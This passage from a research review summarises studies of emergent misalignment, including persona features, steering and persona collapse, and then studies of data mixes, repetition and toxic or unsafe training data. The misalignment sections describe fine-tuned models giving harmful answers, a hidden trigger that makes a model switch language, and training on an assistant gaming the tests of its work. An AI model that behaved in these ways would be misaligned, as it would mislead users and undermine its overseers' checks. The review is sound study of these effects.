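This is strong evidence that the directions existed before fine-tuning and can cause the behaviour, but it is less clear that they represent only misalignment. The model with the directions removed also failed to learn the bad advice, so the intervention may have prevented it from playing any kind of bad adviser. Removing the directions after fine-tuning eliminated only about a third of the misalignment. The educational control also did not work in this model as it had in GPT-4o. The model gave 4.5–8.0% misaligned answers after training on educational code and 1.8–5.2% after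 training on insecure code.

### Comparing models and steering them

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for the responsible directions in four open-weight models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. They trained one copy of each model on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice and another on good advice about the same subject. The copies trained on harmful advice gave misaligned answers 17–35% of the time, and the others almost never did.

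The researchers then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into a large number of features, only a few of which are active at a time. For each feature $i$ they calculated

$$\Delta_i = \bar{a}_i^{\,\text{harmful}} - \bar{a}_i^{\,\text{good}}$$

where $\bar{a}_i$ is the feature's average activation on the test questions. Changes that come from training on medicine as such cancel out. Most of the features that shifted had no obvious connection with alignment. Among those that did, harmful training strengthened features for sarcasm, manipulation, role-play and attempts to make a model drop its restrictions. It weakened features for refusal, safety and the assistant's identity.

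A feature that changes during fine-tuning need not cause the misalignment, so Vetter and colleagues tested about 30 candidates per model by steering. They added a multiple of the feature's direction $d_i$ to the activations $h$ of the copy trained on good advice:

$$h' = h + \alpha\, d_i$$

About a fifth of the candidate features led to coherent but misaligned answers. In Gemma 3 27B, one feature linked to requests for an "evil" assistant raised the rate of misaligned answers to 62%, compared with 35% for the most misaligned fine-tuned copy. Randomly chosen features from the same lists had almost no effect. But in Qwen2.5-7B, the feature with the largest effect raised the rate to only 16%, which was lower than the rate from harmful fine-tuning on any of the three subjects.

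Steering also reduced misalignment. Strengthening a feature for statements about the assistant's role cut misaligned answers in the medical copy of Llama 3.1 8B from 22.9% to 1.7%. However, weakening the features that caused the most misalignment in Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 2 9B did not reliably undo it, so a feature that can cause misalignment is not always the one through which fine-tuning caused it.

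### Human-written text

If the persona directions come from pretraining, some kinds of document should activate them. Vetter and colleagues ranked a million web pages by how strongly they activated the features that had worked in steering. The top pages were often about villains, domination or manipulation, though features for sarcasm responded to a tone that appeared across many subjects. (A later section covers ways of tracing a behaviour to individual training examples.)

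Fine-tuning on these human-written pages did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, even when the researchers arranged them as questions and answers. The highest rate was 4.6%, in a model that gave incoherent answers 32% of the time. When a language model wrote new questions and answers based on the same pages, the rate reached 10.4%, with fewer than 10% of answers incoherent. New pairs based on random pages reached only 4.0% in the same model, so the subject matter had an effect, but only when the text was in a suitable form.

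Zhang and colleagues produced broad misalignment by training models on human-written answers from an online chemistry forum. The most downvoted answers had a larger effect than the most popular ones. All of these texts were replies to questions, so the format may matter more than whether a machine wrote the words. But the popular answers also caused some misalignment, which suggests that part of the effect was the general weakening of safety training that any fine-tuning can cause.

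### When personas blur together

Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, propose that harmful fine-tuning also damages the model's ability to keep personas distinct. In their account, the personas themselves become cruder and less stable, whereas in the persona explanation they stay intact and the model selects a worse one.

Researchers compared three versions of each of four large models: the original, one trained on insecure code and one trained on secure code. Average alignment scores on the usual eight questions confirmed that the versions trained on insecure code were misaligned.

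| Model | Original | Secure code | Insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

Each version then played 100 characters, such as a tour guide specialising in Himalayan plants, and answered 30 questions about morality on a scale from 0 to 5, ten times each. The original GPT-4o chose 0 or 5 for 19% of its answers, compared with 48% after fine-tuning on secure code and 73% after fine-tuning on insecure code. Each character's repeated answers to the same question also became less consistent. In GPT-4o, they differed by four or more points in 109 of the 3,000 combinations of character and question after insecure code, in two after secure code and in none for the original model.

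Inside Qwen3-235B, Costa and Vicente measured how many directions the differences between characters occupied, using the participation ratio:

$$PR = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

Here $\lambda_i$ is the variance along direction $i$. Four directions with equal variance give a ratio of 4, while variances of 7, 1, 1 and 1 give 1.9. Moving every character the same distance towards villainy would leave the ratio unchanged. After fine-tuning on insecure code, the last layer's ratio was 10.5% lower than in the original model, and about 7 percentage points of that drop were specific to insecure code. Averaged over all layers, the difference between the two kinds of code was only half a percentage point.

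When the original models played toxic characters, they gave low ratings to care and fairness, but the versions fine-tuned on insecure code, without role-play, still rated both highly. This is evidence against the idea that fine-tuning simply switches the model to one of the villains the researchers tried. But fine-tuning on secure code also made answers much less stable, so much of the instability comes from fine-tuning in general. The collapse and persona accounts are compatible, and Costa and Vicente present collapse as one aspect of emergent misalignment. Steering experiments give direct causal evidence for the persona directions, but nobody has yet shown that preventing the collapse would prevent the misalignment.

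*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) questions the idea of a general switch for a different reason. It compares the original model's activations on each question with its activations on the training data. According to Costa and Vicente's summary, a question's distance from the centre of the training data predicts how harmful the answer will be after fine-tuning, and a prompt that asks for an evil persona produces a different pattern. Zhang and colleagues also found that activations from before fine-tuning explained 20% to 50% of the variation in alignment scores across questions. A persona direction may explain why the effect spreads at all, while similarity to the training data may explain why it affects some questions more than others.

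### Wrong answers with no harmful content

Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, trained models on false answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport. They sorted the answers into five levels of wrongness, from a small slip in a calculation to nonsense. With the mildest mathematical errors, Qwen3.6-27B gave misaligned answers to 4% of unrelated questions, and with the worst errors to more than 60%. The training data contained no harmful advice. (Their learning rate was five times the one that Domingues and colleagues used on the similar-sized Qwen3.8-27B.)

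Misalignment was greater when the original model had more strongly favoured the true answer over the false one. After fine-tuning, the model stated wrong answers when it replied freely but still gave the true ones a higher probability in multiple-choice questions. The researchers think this inconsistency causes the misalignment. The inconsistency also fits the persona explanation, because liars can tell what is true but say something else.

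More absurd answers may differ from mild errors in other ways, so the researchers ran a further experiment that kept the false claim constant. They took 12 real news events and taught the model a false outcome for each in two ways. Some training answers came from a model told to assert the false outcome, and others came from a model given a coherent story in which it was true. The story-based answers produced less misalignment for 11 of the 12 events. A truthfulness probe showed that they also did more to make the trained model represent the false outcome as true. Among the models trained on bare assertions, misalignment was higher where the probe still favoured the truth more strongly (correlation 0.96).

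This matters for anyone who updates a model with new facts. A safety filter flagged at most 2.2% of each of these datasets, and persona vectors (directions for particular traits, explained in a later section) did not distinguish the more harmful version from the other. The main relationship also appeared in a smaller Qwen model and in Gemma-4-31B, but nobody has tested it in other model families.

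### Diluting bad examples with clean ones

Mixing good examples in with bad ones weakens the effect of the bad ones on the model's answers to the standard questions. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations, and fewer than 0.4% of its answers to these questions were misaligned, even when 90% of the data was insecure code.

But when a prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, which resembles the training data, the rate of misaligned answers was 22.3% when 20% of the training data was insecure code and only slightly higher, 25.0%, when 90% was. The clean examples had restricted the misalignment to prompts that looked like code without removing it. GPT-4.1 gave a similar result, though its rate rose more, from 31.2% to 43.3%.

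The bad data in these experiments worked on their own, but Clarke and colleagues found cases where bad data produced a hidden behaviour only when clean examples were added. They trained a small model on lists of numbers written by a copy of the model that was told to answer in German. The lists contained no words, and every prompt included the same name. The trained model never answered in German. When the researchers added similar lists from the original model, with other names in the prompts, the trained model answered in German up to 72% of the time if a prompt mentioned the name used with the German copy, and not otherwise.

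With the total number of examples fixed, the model gave no German answers when all of the lists were clean or when all came from the German-speaking copy. The rate peaked at 59%, when 30% of the lists came from that copy. In the bird-name experiment, adding clean examples with modern names also strengthened the effect, raising Qwen3-8B's rate of 19th-century answers from 8% to 72% on prompts with the special name. Clarke and colleagues also trained on examples of an assistant gaming the test of its work, under an instruction that invited this (a precaution called inoculation prompting, which a later section covers). Training on these examples alone left misalignment under that instruction at 6.7%, close to the untrained model's 4.3%, but training on them mixed with other examples raised it to 15.7%.

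The proposed explanation is that the model links the trait to the task (continuing a list of numbers) instead of the trigger (the name). The two always appear together in the bad examples, so either could explain the trait, but the task is the larger feature, and linking the trait to it fits the data with a smaller change to the model. People don't ask for lists of numbers in ordinary conversation, so the trait never appears there. Clean examples contain the task without the trait, which leaves only the trigger to explain it.

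Clarke and colleagues put this into a regression model with a penalty on large weights. The share of the trait that appears in ordinary conversation when the trigger is present is

$$L = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}}$$

where $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of bad and clean examples, and $q$ is the similarity of their tasks, from 0 to 1. The constants $a$ and $c$ express how strongly the penalty resists using the task and the trigger, and $a$ is much smaller. The table applies the formula to 30,000 examples with $q = 1$ and the paper's illustrative constants, $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$.

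| Share of bad examples | Share of the trait that appears |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 17% |
| 10% | 64% |
| 50% | 83% |
| 90% | 65% |
| 100% | 3% |

The model learns little of the trait from too few bad examples, and it can't separate the cues with too few clean ones. The formula gives the right general shape, but its peak is near one half, while the peak in the experiments was lower and varied between repeats. The formula also doesn't explain why a very large number of bad examples sometimes worked without any clean ones.

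The language experiments used only two small models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, although a small handwritten-digit classifier showed the same pattern. Nobody has tested for the pattern in larger models or in pretraining. Even so, it is a reason not to approve a batch of data just because a model trained only on that batch behaved well.

### Spreading bad examples over several subjects

The persona explanation also implies that a fixed amount of bad advice should change answers on unrelated subjects more when it covers several subjects than when it covers one. Bad advice about medicine alone might come from someone who is ignorant of medicine, but bad advice about medicine, money, sport and code points more clearly to someone who gives bad advice in general.

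Nadaf fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on a fixed total of about 230,000 tokens and mainly measured how much the log-probability of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose. The rise was 128.2 when the bad data covered four subjects. Training a separate model on each subject's share of the data and adding their weight changes together gave 115.6, so combining the bad subjects accounted for only about a tenth of the total rise. Harmless data on four subjects gave 115.2, so most of the rise came from varied fine-tuning of any kind.

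Other measures gave weaker or contrary results. Fine-tuning also made good answers more likely, and after Nadaf subtracted that rise, the mixture scored lower than the combined single-subject models but still higher than the harmless mixture. When a language model judged the actual answers, 26.9% were misaligned after training on four subjects, compared with an average of 15.4% after training on one, but this difference could be due to chance. Training on code and financial advice together led to 41.0% misaligned answers, more than training on all four subjects, so which subjects are combined may matter more than how many.

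## Deciding whether to make some examples more frequent on purpose

Developers often control how common each skill or fact is in the training data, because they generate the examples themselves or sample some sources more heavily than others. Making everything equally common gives the model more practice on items that would otherwise be rare. On some tasks, however, a model trained on an uneven mix does better, even when the test covers every item equally.

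### The case for an even mix

As in the earlier birthday example, a power-law training set leaves out more facts than an evenly distributed set of the same size, so a model trained on it does worse on a test that covers every fact equally.

The same problem affects skills that take many examples to learn. Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart (2025), in *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features*, trained networks on artificial sequences built from a hierarchy of rules. The number of examples needed to learn a rule was inversely proportional to the rule's frequency. When all rules were equally common, the network learned them at about the same time and its error dropped sharply. When the rules at one level followed a power law with exponent $\alpha$, the error eventually fell only as $P^{-(\alpha-1)/\alpha}$, where $P$ is the number of examples. With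 an exponent of 2, halving the error takes four times as much data. (These results are for classification. When the network predicted the next symbol instead, the power law didn't change the long-run rate of improvement.)

More training doesn't always make up for a fact being rare in the data. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression*, found that language models learned the most frequent facts first. Each model size had a threshold frequency. Even after ample training, small models failed to learn facts that fell below their threshold and gave false answers instead.

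The best mix also depends on how people will use the model and how much training it will get. Suppose a model handles a situation correctly if it has seen at least one example of it, and two situations make up 90% and 10% of its use. With 3 training examples, the best mix is 75% to 25%. With 11, it is about 55% to 45%. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) derives the same pattern for any number of situations. The best mix approaches an even one as the training budget grows, but with a very small budget it gives common situations an even larger share than they have in actual use.

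These arguments mostly treat each item as something to learn separately. They are weaker when learning one item makes others easier to learn.

### Where an uneven mix did better

In *The Power of Power Law*, Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 0.6 billion parameters from scratch on expressions such as 23 + 15 × 7 − 42 × 3. Each expression had four operations on numbers from 1 to 50, and the model had to give the answer without writing out its working. The researchers defined a skill as an operation together with its number, such as "+3".

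The two versions of the training data differed only in how often each number appeared. In one, all numbers were equally common, and in the other, their frequencies followed a power law with an exponent of 1. The researchers shuffled the numbers before ranking them, so the common ones were not simply the small ones. They then tested models trained on each version on 100,000 expressions in which all numbers were equally common. Averaged over four runs, accuracy was about 82% with the power law and 64% with the even mix.

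The difference was larger in a second task, which used the 120 ways of rearranging five objects. A small transformer was given four rearrangements and had to work out the result of applying them in sequence. It failed to learn this from an even mix but learned it almost perfectly from a power-law mix with an exponent of 1.5. Power-law training was also faster on artificial school maths problems and on questions such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Alice?"

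An even mix can still work if the training data make the problem easier in another way. In another experiment, the researchers trained the transformer on sequences of one, two and three rearrangements as well as four, moving from easier to harder ones. It then learned from an even mix, though its progress sometimes stalled. Using a power-law mix with the same easy-to-hard order greatly reduced the stalls.

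### Why training on an even mix barely starts

To explain these results, Wang and colleagues analysed a simpler task. There are $d$ skills, each with a hidden value $w^*_j$ of $+1$ or $-1$. Every example names $k$ skills, and the answer is the product of their hidden values. The model has one weight $w_j$ per skill and predicts the product of those skills' weights. It starts with small random weights and must learn the hidden values from the products alone.

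In the first step of gradient descent, each weight changes by about

$$\eta\, k\, p_j \left(A^{k-1} w^*_j - B^{k-1} w_j\right), \qquad A = \sum_i p_i\, w_i\, w^*_i, \qquad B = \sum_i p_i\, w_i^2$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $p_j$ is the frequency of skill $j$. The first term pushes the weight towards the hidden value, and the second shrinks it. The quantity $A$ measures how well the current weights agree with the hidden values, giving more importance to common skills.

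The starting weights are random, so about half of them have the wrong sign and the terms in $A$ mostly cancel. With 100 equally common skills, $A$ is typically about a tenth the size of a single weight. With 8 steps, the formula raises $A$ to the seventh power, so the useful part of the push shrinks by a factor of ten million. The model can learn about one skill only if its guesses about the other seven are already partly right, which they aren't at the start of training.

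A power law reduces the cancellation because a few common skills dominate the sum. The table shows the effect for 100 skills and 8 steps, using the typical (root-mean-square) size of $A$.

| Exponent | Share of the most common skill | Starting signal ($A^7$), relative to an even mix | Average draws per appearance of the rarest skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 5.4% | 4 | 186 |
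| 1 | 19% | 550 | 519 |
| 1.5 | 41% | 40,000 | 2,413 |
| 2 | 61% | 420,000 | 16,350 |

At first, even the rarest skill benefits. With an exponent of 1.5, it appears only a twenty-fourth as often as in an even mix, but the signal is 40,000 times as strong, so the push on its weight is about 1,700 times as large. As the model learns the common skills, $A$ grows and it learns the other skills faster. Once $A$ is large, the main limit on learning a rare skill is how seldom it appears, so the last column of the table matters most.

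Training on the rearrangement task went through similar stages. After the model had begun to learn the common rearrangements, the researchers measured the gradient on examples with one rare rearrangement and three others. The gradient was much larger when the other three were among the most common than when they were of medium frequency.

### The two bounds

For an even mix, Wang and colleagues proved a lower bound that applies to a broad class of training methods, including ordinary stochastic gradient descent on squared error. Unless the method uses an enormous amount of computation, it needs at least about $d^{k/2}$ examples. For a power law, they proved that gradient descent succeeds with about $d^{2\alpha}$. With 100 skills, 8 steps and an exponent of 1.5, and ignoring constants and logarithms, this gives

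$$100^{8/2} = 10^8 \text{ for the even mix}, \qquad 100^{2 \times 1.5} = 10^6 \text{ for the power law.}$$

The second bound has several conditions:

- The exponent must be greater than 1.
- The number of steps must be even and must stay fixed as the number of skills grows. (With an even number of steps, reversing the sign of every weight leaves all the products unchanged, so either set of signs is a correct solution.)
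- The model must already have the right form, a product of one weight per skill. It also needs random starting weights of a suitable size, a small enough learning rate and large enough batches.

The bounds show an advantage only if $k$ is greater than $4\alpha$. The second bound hides a constant that grows with the number of steps, so the real saving in the example could be much smaller than a hundredfold.

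The researchers' main experiments used four-step problems, for which these bounds cannot show that the power law needs fewer examples. That would require an exponent below 1, but the theorem applies only to exponents above 1. The analysis gives a plausible reason for the flat start, but the evidence that a skew helps with four-step problems comes from the experiments.

*Limitations of Using Identical Distributions for Training and Testing* (2025) supports the general idea by proving that efficient methods can learn some classes of functions from a suitable training distribution but not from one that matches the test distribution.

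### How strong to make the skew

On the rearrangement task, training stayed stuck with exponents of 0.5 and 0.75 but succeeded with 1, 1.25 and 1.5. The model trained with the highest exponent learned fastest at first but ended up behind the others because it was still learning the rare rearrangements.

In those runs, the most common rearrangements were the first in numerical order, starting with the one that leaves everything in place. When the researchers randomly chose which rearrangements would be most common, an exponent of 1 was no longer enough, though 1.5 still worked. So making easy skills more common seems to help, but it isn't essential.

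A skew with many small steps in frequency also worked better than one with a few large steps. When the researchers divided the rearrangements into groups and made all members of a group equally common, the model learned faster with 60 groups than with 5.

### Facts about invented people

Recalling a fact is simpler than combining several skills, but models can also be slow to start learning to do it. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained a model with 44 million parameters on biographies of invented people. Each person had six attributes, such as a birthplace and an employer. Every biography used a new combination of sentence patterns, and the tests used patterns the model had not seen for that person.

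The model learned in three phases. It quickly learned general statistics, such as which birthplaces were possible. It then reached a plateau, during which its score hardly changed and it had still learned nothing about any individual. Finally, it began to learn facts about particular people. The plateau's length was nearly proportional to the number of people.

During the plateau, the model was building a recall circuit. Early attention combines the parts of a person's name, the next layers retrieve what the model has stored about that person, and late attention moves the requested attribute to where the answer goes. Until the last connection forms, errors in the answer lead to corrections on irrelevant words instead of the name, so the model stores facts very slowly.

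To test this explanation, the researchers trained a second model from scratch, using the first model's attention patterns in place of its own. When the patterns came from after the first model's plateau, the second model had no plateau. Patterns from very early in training worked worse than untrained ones, because at that stage the first model attended mainly to words about the type of fact and not to the name.

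A circuit that forms for some people also works for others, so making a few people very common can shorten the plateau for everyone. With 16,000 training steps, the plateau was shortest at an exponent between 0.6 and 0.8, regardless of the number of people. Larger exponents lengthened it, probably because the model overfitted to the most common people.

The best exponent for the model's final knowledge was higher when there were more people or fewer training steps, because the plateau then took up more of the run. After the plateau, an even mix is best, since the rarest people limit the total. A mild skew does moderate harm. With 64,000 people and an exponent of 0.7, the rarest person appears about 31% as often as in an even mix, compared with 9% for an exponent of 1.

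Changing the mix during training can avoid much of this trade-off. Zucchet and colleagues trained a model first on a subset of the people and then on all of them equally. It recalled more facts than models trained throughout on an even mix or the best fixed power law, especially when there were many people. Most of these comparisons used only one run per setting, so small differences between schedules may not be reliable.

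The people in the first subset should stay in the later mix. When the researchers fine-tuned a trained model on new people only, it lost much of what it had learned about the original ones within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones.

Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, derived how much repetition shortens a plateau in a simpler task. The input is a sequence of $T$ items, each a list of $d$ numbers, and the answer depends on only one of the items. If that item is a fixed, repeated one with probability $p$, the length of the plateau is proportional to

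$$\frac{T\sqrt{d}}{\sqrt{p^2 d + (1-p)^2}}$$

With $d = 64$, repeating the item in a quarter of the examples shortens the plateau by about half, and repeating it in half of them shortens it by about three quarters. The benefit also appeared on test data without repetition, but it was temporary. In the long run, the model learned more slowly than without repetition, and more realistic transformers also overfitted. Repetition still shortened the plateaus of those transformers, but the exact formula didn't hold for them.

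### Repeating a small random subset

Repeating examples can help even if it doesn't make any skill more common in the training data. In *Emergent Properties with Repeated Examples*, Charton and Kempe (2024) trained small transformers on mathematical problems and repeated some randomly chosen examples. One task was to multiply two numbers of up to a million and give the remainder after dividing the product by 67. Every model trained on 600 million examples, counting repeats, but the number of different examples varied.

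When nearly every example was new, none of 30 models learned the task. With 50 million different examples, each used about 12 times, 7 of 25 models learned it completely. With 10 million or fewer, the models overfitted and none succeeded.

The researchers then combined repeated and new examples. They drew a quarter of the training examples from a fixed random set of 2.5 million, repeating each about 60 times, and generated the rest fresh. This way, 58% of models learned the multiplication task completely. In another task, finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers, repeating each of 50,000 examples about 3,000 times raised the number of divisors that models got right from 25 to 67 out of 100.

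Carefully choosing which examples to repeat made little difference, but models failed to learn unless each training batch contained both repeated and new examples. Charton and Kempe suspected that networks respond differently to examples they have seen before, but could not explain how.

*Less Data, Faster Training* (Liu, Goel and colleagues, 2026) identifies a more specific cause. In a random sample of $N$ examples, chance correlations are typically about $1/\sqrt{N}$ in size, so they are stronger in a small sample. These correlations make a network's last layer grow quickly. A larger last layer then sends larger corrections back to the first layer, where the network has to learn the useful features.

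In one test, a network had to learn the product of six of its 20 inputs, each $+1$ or $-1$, without being told which six. It took about 1,500 steps with 16,384 examples and more than 2,000 with all 1,048,576 possible inputs. Every step processed the whole dataset, so training on the smaller dataset took about a hundredth of the computation.

A first phase of training on repeated examples sped up later learning about as much with random labels as with true ones. Changing the initial size of each layer's weights, or giving each layer its own learning rate, could greatly reduce the small dataset's advantage and sometimes removed it. In these tasks, repetition therefore has much the same effect as careful tuning.

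Liu and colleagues also got good results with separate phases, in which the training set grew over time. This result seems to conflict with the finding that every batch must mix repeated and new examples, but the tasks and training methods differed. A developer should probably test both arrangements.

Liu and colleagues do not expect a similar effect in most ordinary web text, which already contains many duplicates and has less structure than a mathematical task. Repetition is more likely to help when fine-tuning on worked reasoning. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that, with a fixed number of training updates, more passes through a smaller set of long solutions worked much better than training on a larger set. Accuracy on the training text was a useful guide to when to stop training, but the paper found no rule for choosing the size of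 the set in advance.

In ordinary pretraining, choosing examples to suit the stage of training has produced a smaller gain. In *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) estimated when a 290-million-parameter model would learn each token in a large body of text. They continued training from step 2,000 with more of the samples whose tokens the model was about to learn, and the loss on held-out text fell 11% faster. A version that kept adjusting the mix after the first 1,000 steps sped up training by a factor of about 1.12.

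### Choosing and scheduling a mix

A developer who wants an even mix of training examples first needs to decide what it should be even over, because an even mix of inputs can be a very uneven mix of skills. *Shattered Compositionality* (Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues, 2026) includes an example in which a model learns to compare numbers. If a developer draws pairs of four-digit numbers at random, only 0.1% will differ in the last digit alone, so the model will get little practice at the closest comparisons. The paper's balanced version deliberately includes many pairs that share their leading digits.

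The next step is to train a small model on the even mix and plot its loss. If the loss falls steadily from the beginning, there is no plateau to shorten, and a skew would mainly slow the learning of rare items. If the loss stays flat for a long time, easier examples, worked steps and different learning rates are worth trying first, since they may remove the same obstacle as a skew would without reducing practice on the rare items.

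If the model is still stuck, the next step is to compare a few exponents. Reasonable ranges to try are 0.6 to 0.8 for separate facts and 1 to 1.5 for tasks that combine several skills, but these come from small artificial tasks and may not suit other data. The easier skills should be more common if their difficulty is known, and otherwise the ranking should be random. The test for every run should use either the mix of skills expected in use or an even mix, because a test with the training frequencies would give too little weight to rare skills.

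Once performance starts to improve, the training data should move towards the even mix or the mix expected in use, while keeping the earlier examples. A gradual change may work better than a sudden one, since Liu and colleagues got faster learning when they enlarged the training set in six phases. If the training budget is too small to cover the rare items properly, keeping some skew until the end may be better.

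It helps to measure accuracy separately for common, moderately common and rare items during training. The following signs suggest that the skew is too strong or has lasted too long.

| Sign | Probable cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Common items are nearly perfect, but rare ones hardly improve | Rare items appear too seldom | Move to a more even mix |
| Test loss rises while training loss falls | The model is overfitting to repeated examples | Repeat a larger set, or repeat it less often |
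| A run with a smaller exponent overtakes | Rare items now limit progress | Make the change to an even mix earlier |
| The model ignores new information in its prompt | Strong repetition has favoured memory | Lower the exponent and include more varied items |

A model can also learn to use frequency as a shortcut. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) trained language models to compare facts about countries, such as their areas. When the text mentioned some countries much more often than others, the models went through an early phase in which their answers depended on how often each country appeared. This phase nearly disappeared when both the ordinary text and the comparison examples mentioned each country about equally often. If a model does much worse on pairs in which the less common item is the right answer than on pairs in which the more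 common item is right, it is probably still relying on frequency.

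## Deciding whether to include more of one kind of content on purpose

Many developers filter toxic text, such as insults and hate speech, out of pretraining data because a model tends to write like the text it has learned from. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) supports this practice for small language models. Dropping all toxic sentences, 3.39% of the text, significantly reduced measured bias and slightly harmed performance. Dropping the same number of non-toxic sentences harmed performance just as much but reduced bias less.

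However, most people use a model only after post-training, the fine-tuning that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. The data that gives the best pretrained model may not give the best assistant.

### Adding toxic text

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, trained models with 1 billion parameters on clean web text plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum with a lot of toxic content. They raised 4chan's share from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points. They kept the clean text at about 20 billion tokens throughout, so a shortage of it can't explain any differences between the models.

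The researchers then tried to make the models less toxic by adding an instruction to be respectful, steering the 30 attention heads that carried the most information about toxicity, or fine-tuning. An automatic scorer rated toxicity from 0 to 100 in the models' continuations of 3,000 prompts about demographic groups. The table compares the clean models with those whose training data was 10% 4chan posts. It also gives the loss on ordinary web text, where lower means better language modelling.

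| Treatment | Toxicity, clean data | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss, clean data | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
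| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

Without steering, the toxic 4chan data made the model more toxic. With steering, toxicity fell as 4chan's share of the training data rose to 10%, then increased again but stayed below that of the steered clean model. The best share probably depends on the model and the data, so 10% is not a general recommendation.

The benefit was much larger with preference training, which uses pairs of better and worse answers, than with supervised fine-tuning, which uses only examples to imitate. This may be because the pairs also show the model what to avoid. Preference training lowered toxicity by 22 points in the 4chan model and by 2.5 in the clean one.

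Strong steering raised the loss from 2.62 to 3.23, which means the probability the model typically gives to the correct next token fell by about 46%. Weak steering lowered that probability by about 3%.

The advantage was also smaller on a second set of prompts, unfinished sentences that tend to draw toxic completions. On these prompts, the 4chan model with medium steering had a toxicity of 14.3 and a loss of 2.85, while the clean model with strong steering had a toxicity of 13.3 and a loss of 2.88. Adding toxic data made almost no difference to toxicity at that level of language quality.

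### A separate direction for toxicity

Li and colleagues explain the benefit by how networks store concepts. A network usually has to represent more concepts than its activations have dimensions, so some concepts share overlapping directions. If toxic text is rare, the direction for toxicity may overlap heavily with directions for more common concepts, and steering against toxicity will disturb those too. The researchers measure this overlap, or entanglement, as

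$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

where $v_i$ is the direction for concept $i$, scaled to length 1. If the entanglement is 0.8, moving the activations one unit along $v_i$ also moves them 0.8 units along another concept's direction. At 0.1, the side effect is only 0.1 units.

To test whether frequency affects entanglement, researchers trained a tiny transformer with four-dimensional activations on 12 different sequences. Twelve directions in four dimensions must overlap somewhat, and at least one of them must have an entanglement of 0.43 or more. When the researchers made one group of sequences rare, it had higher entanglement than the others, and as they made it more common, its entanglement fell towards the others' level of about 0.8.

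The evidence from the language models is less direct. The researchers trained a probe on each attention head to distinguish toxic from non-toxic statements. The probes were on average about 0.9 percentage points more accurate in the model trained with 25% 4chan posts than in the clean model. The difference is small, but the 4chan model also had more heads with especially accurate probes, and steering uses only the best heads.

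Probe accuracy measures how easily toxicity can be read from the activations, but not how much the toxicity direction overlaps with other concepts. Less overlap should also make steering less damaging, but weak steering raised the loss by 0.03 in both models, and strong steering raised it by 0.61 in the 4chan model and 0.28 in the clean one. The 4chan model's advantage came from a larger drop in toxicity at each strength. Less overlap is therefore a plausible explanation that still needs a direct test in a language model.

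Exposure to bad content in pretraining can also make later fine-tuning riskier. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), a larger share of misaligned responses in pretraining roughly doubled how far misalignment from narrow fine-tuning spread on the hardest task.

### Removing unsafe images

Results for image generators seem to favour filtering. Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, trained the same model several times on about 8 million captioned pictures, changing only the share of unsafe ones, such as pictures of violence or nudity. Each trained model then generated 10,000 pictures, 9,000 of them from prompts chosen to elicit unsafe content.

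The model trained without unsafe pictures still produced unsafe outputs 16.6% of the time. The rate rose to 20.6% when 1.2% of the training pictures were unsafe, to 25.5% at 5%, and to 26.4% at 9.6%. Filtering did not measurably reduce picture quality. Ordinary prompts led to unsafe pictures about 1% of the time in every model, with or without filtering.

The share of unsafe pictures mattered more than their number. The same 96,000 unsafe pictures led to 20.6% unsafe outputs when they were part of the full dataset and 26.2% when they were part of a dataset of 1 million. The kind of unsafe picture also mattered, and the most common kind did not have the largest effect. Weapons made up 37.5% of the unsafe pictures in the original dataset but accounted for only 0.8 of the 4.1 points that unsafe pictures added to the unsafe rate, while nudity made up 27.9% and accounted for 1.8 points. A developer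 with limited time should therefore consider how much each category adds to the unsafe rate, as well as how common it is, when deciding where to start.

When Friedrich and colleagues removed every training picture that any of four safety classifiers had flagged, the rate of unsafe outputs was still 13.6%, so unsafe pictures missed by the filter don't explain the problem. The computer-generated pictures that made up most of the training set don't seem to be the cause either, because training on filtered web pictures gave a higher rate, 23.1%. The most likely explanation is that the model can combine harmless elements into a harmful picture. For example, it could learn about knives from cookery pictures and about frightened faces from film stills. Replacing the component that reads the prompt with a version trained for safety lowered the rate to 9.6%.

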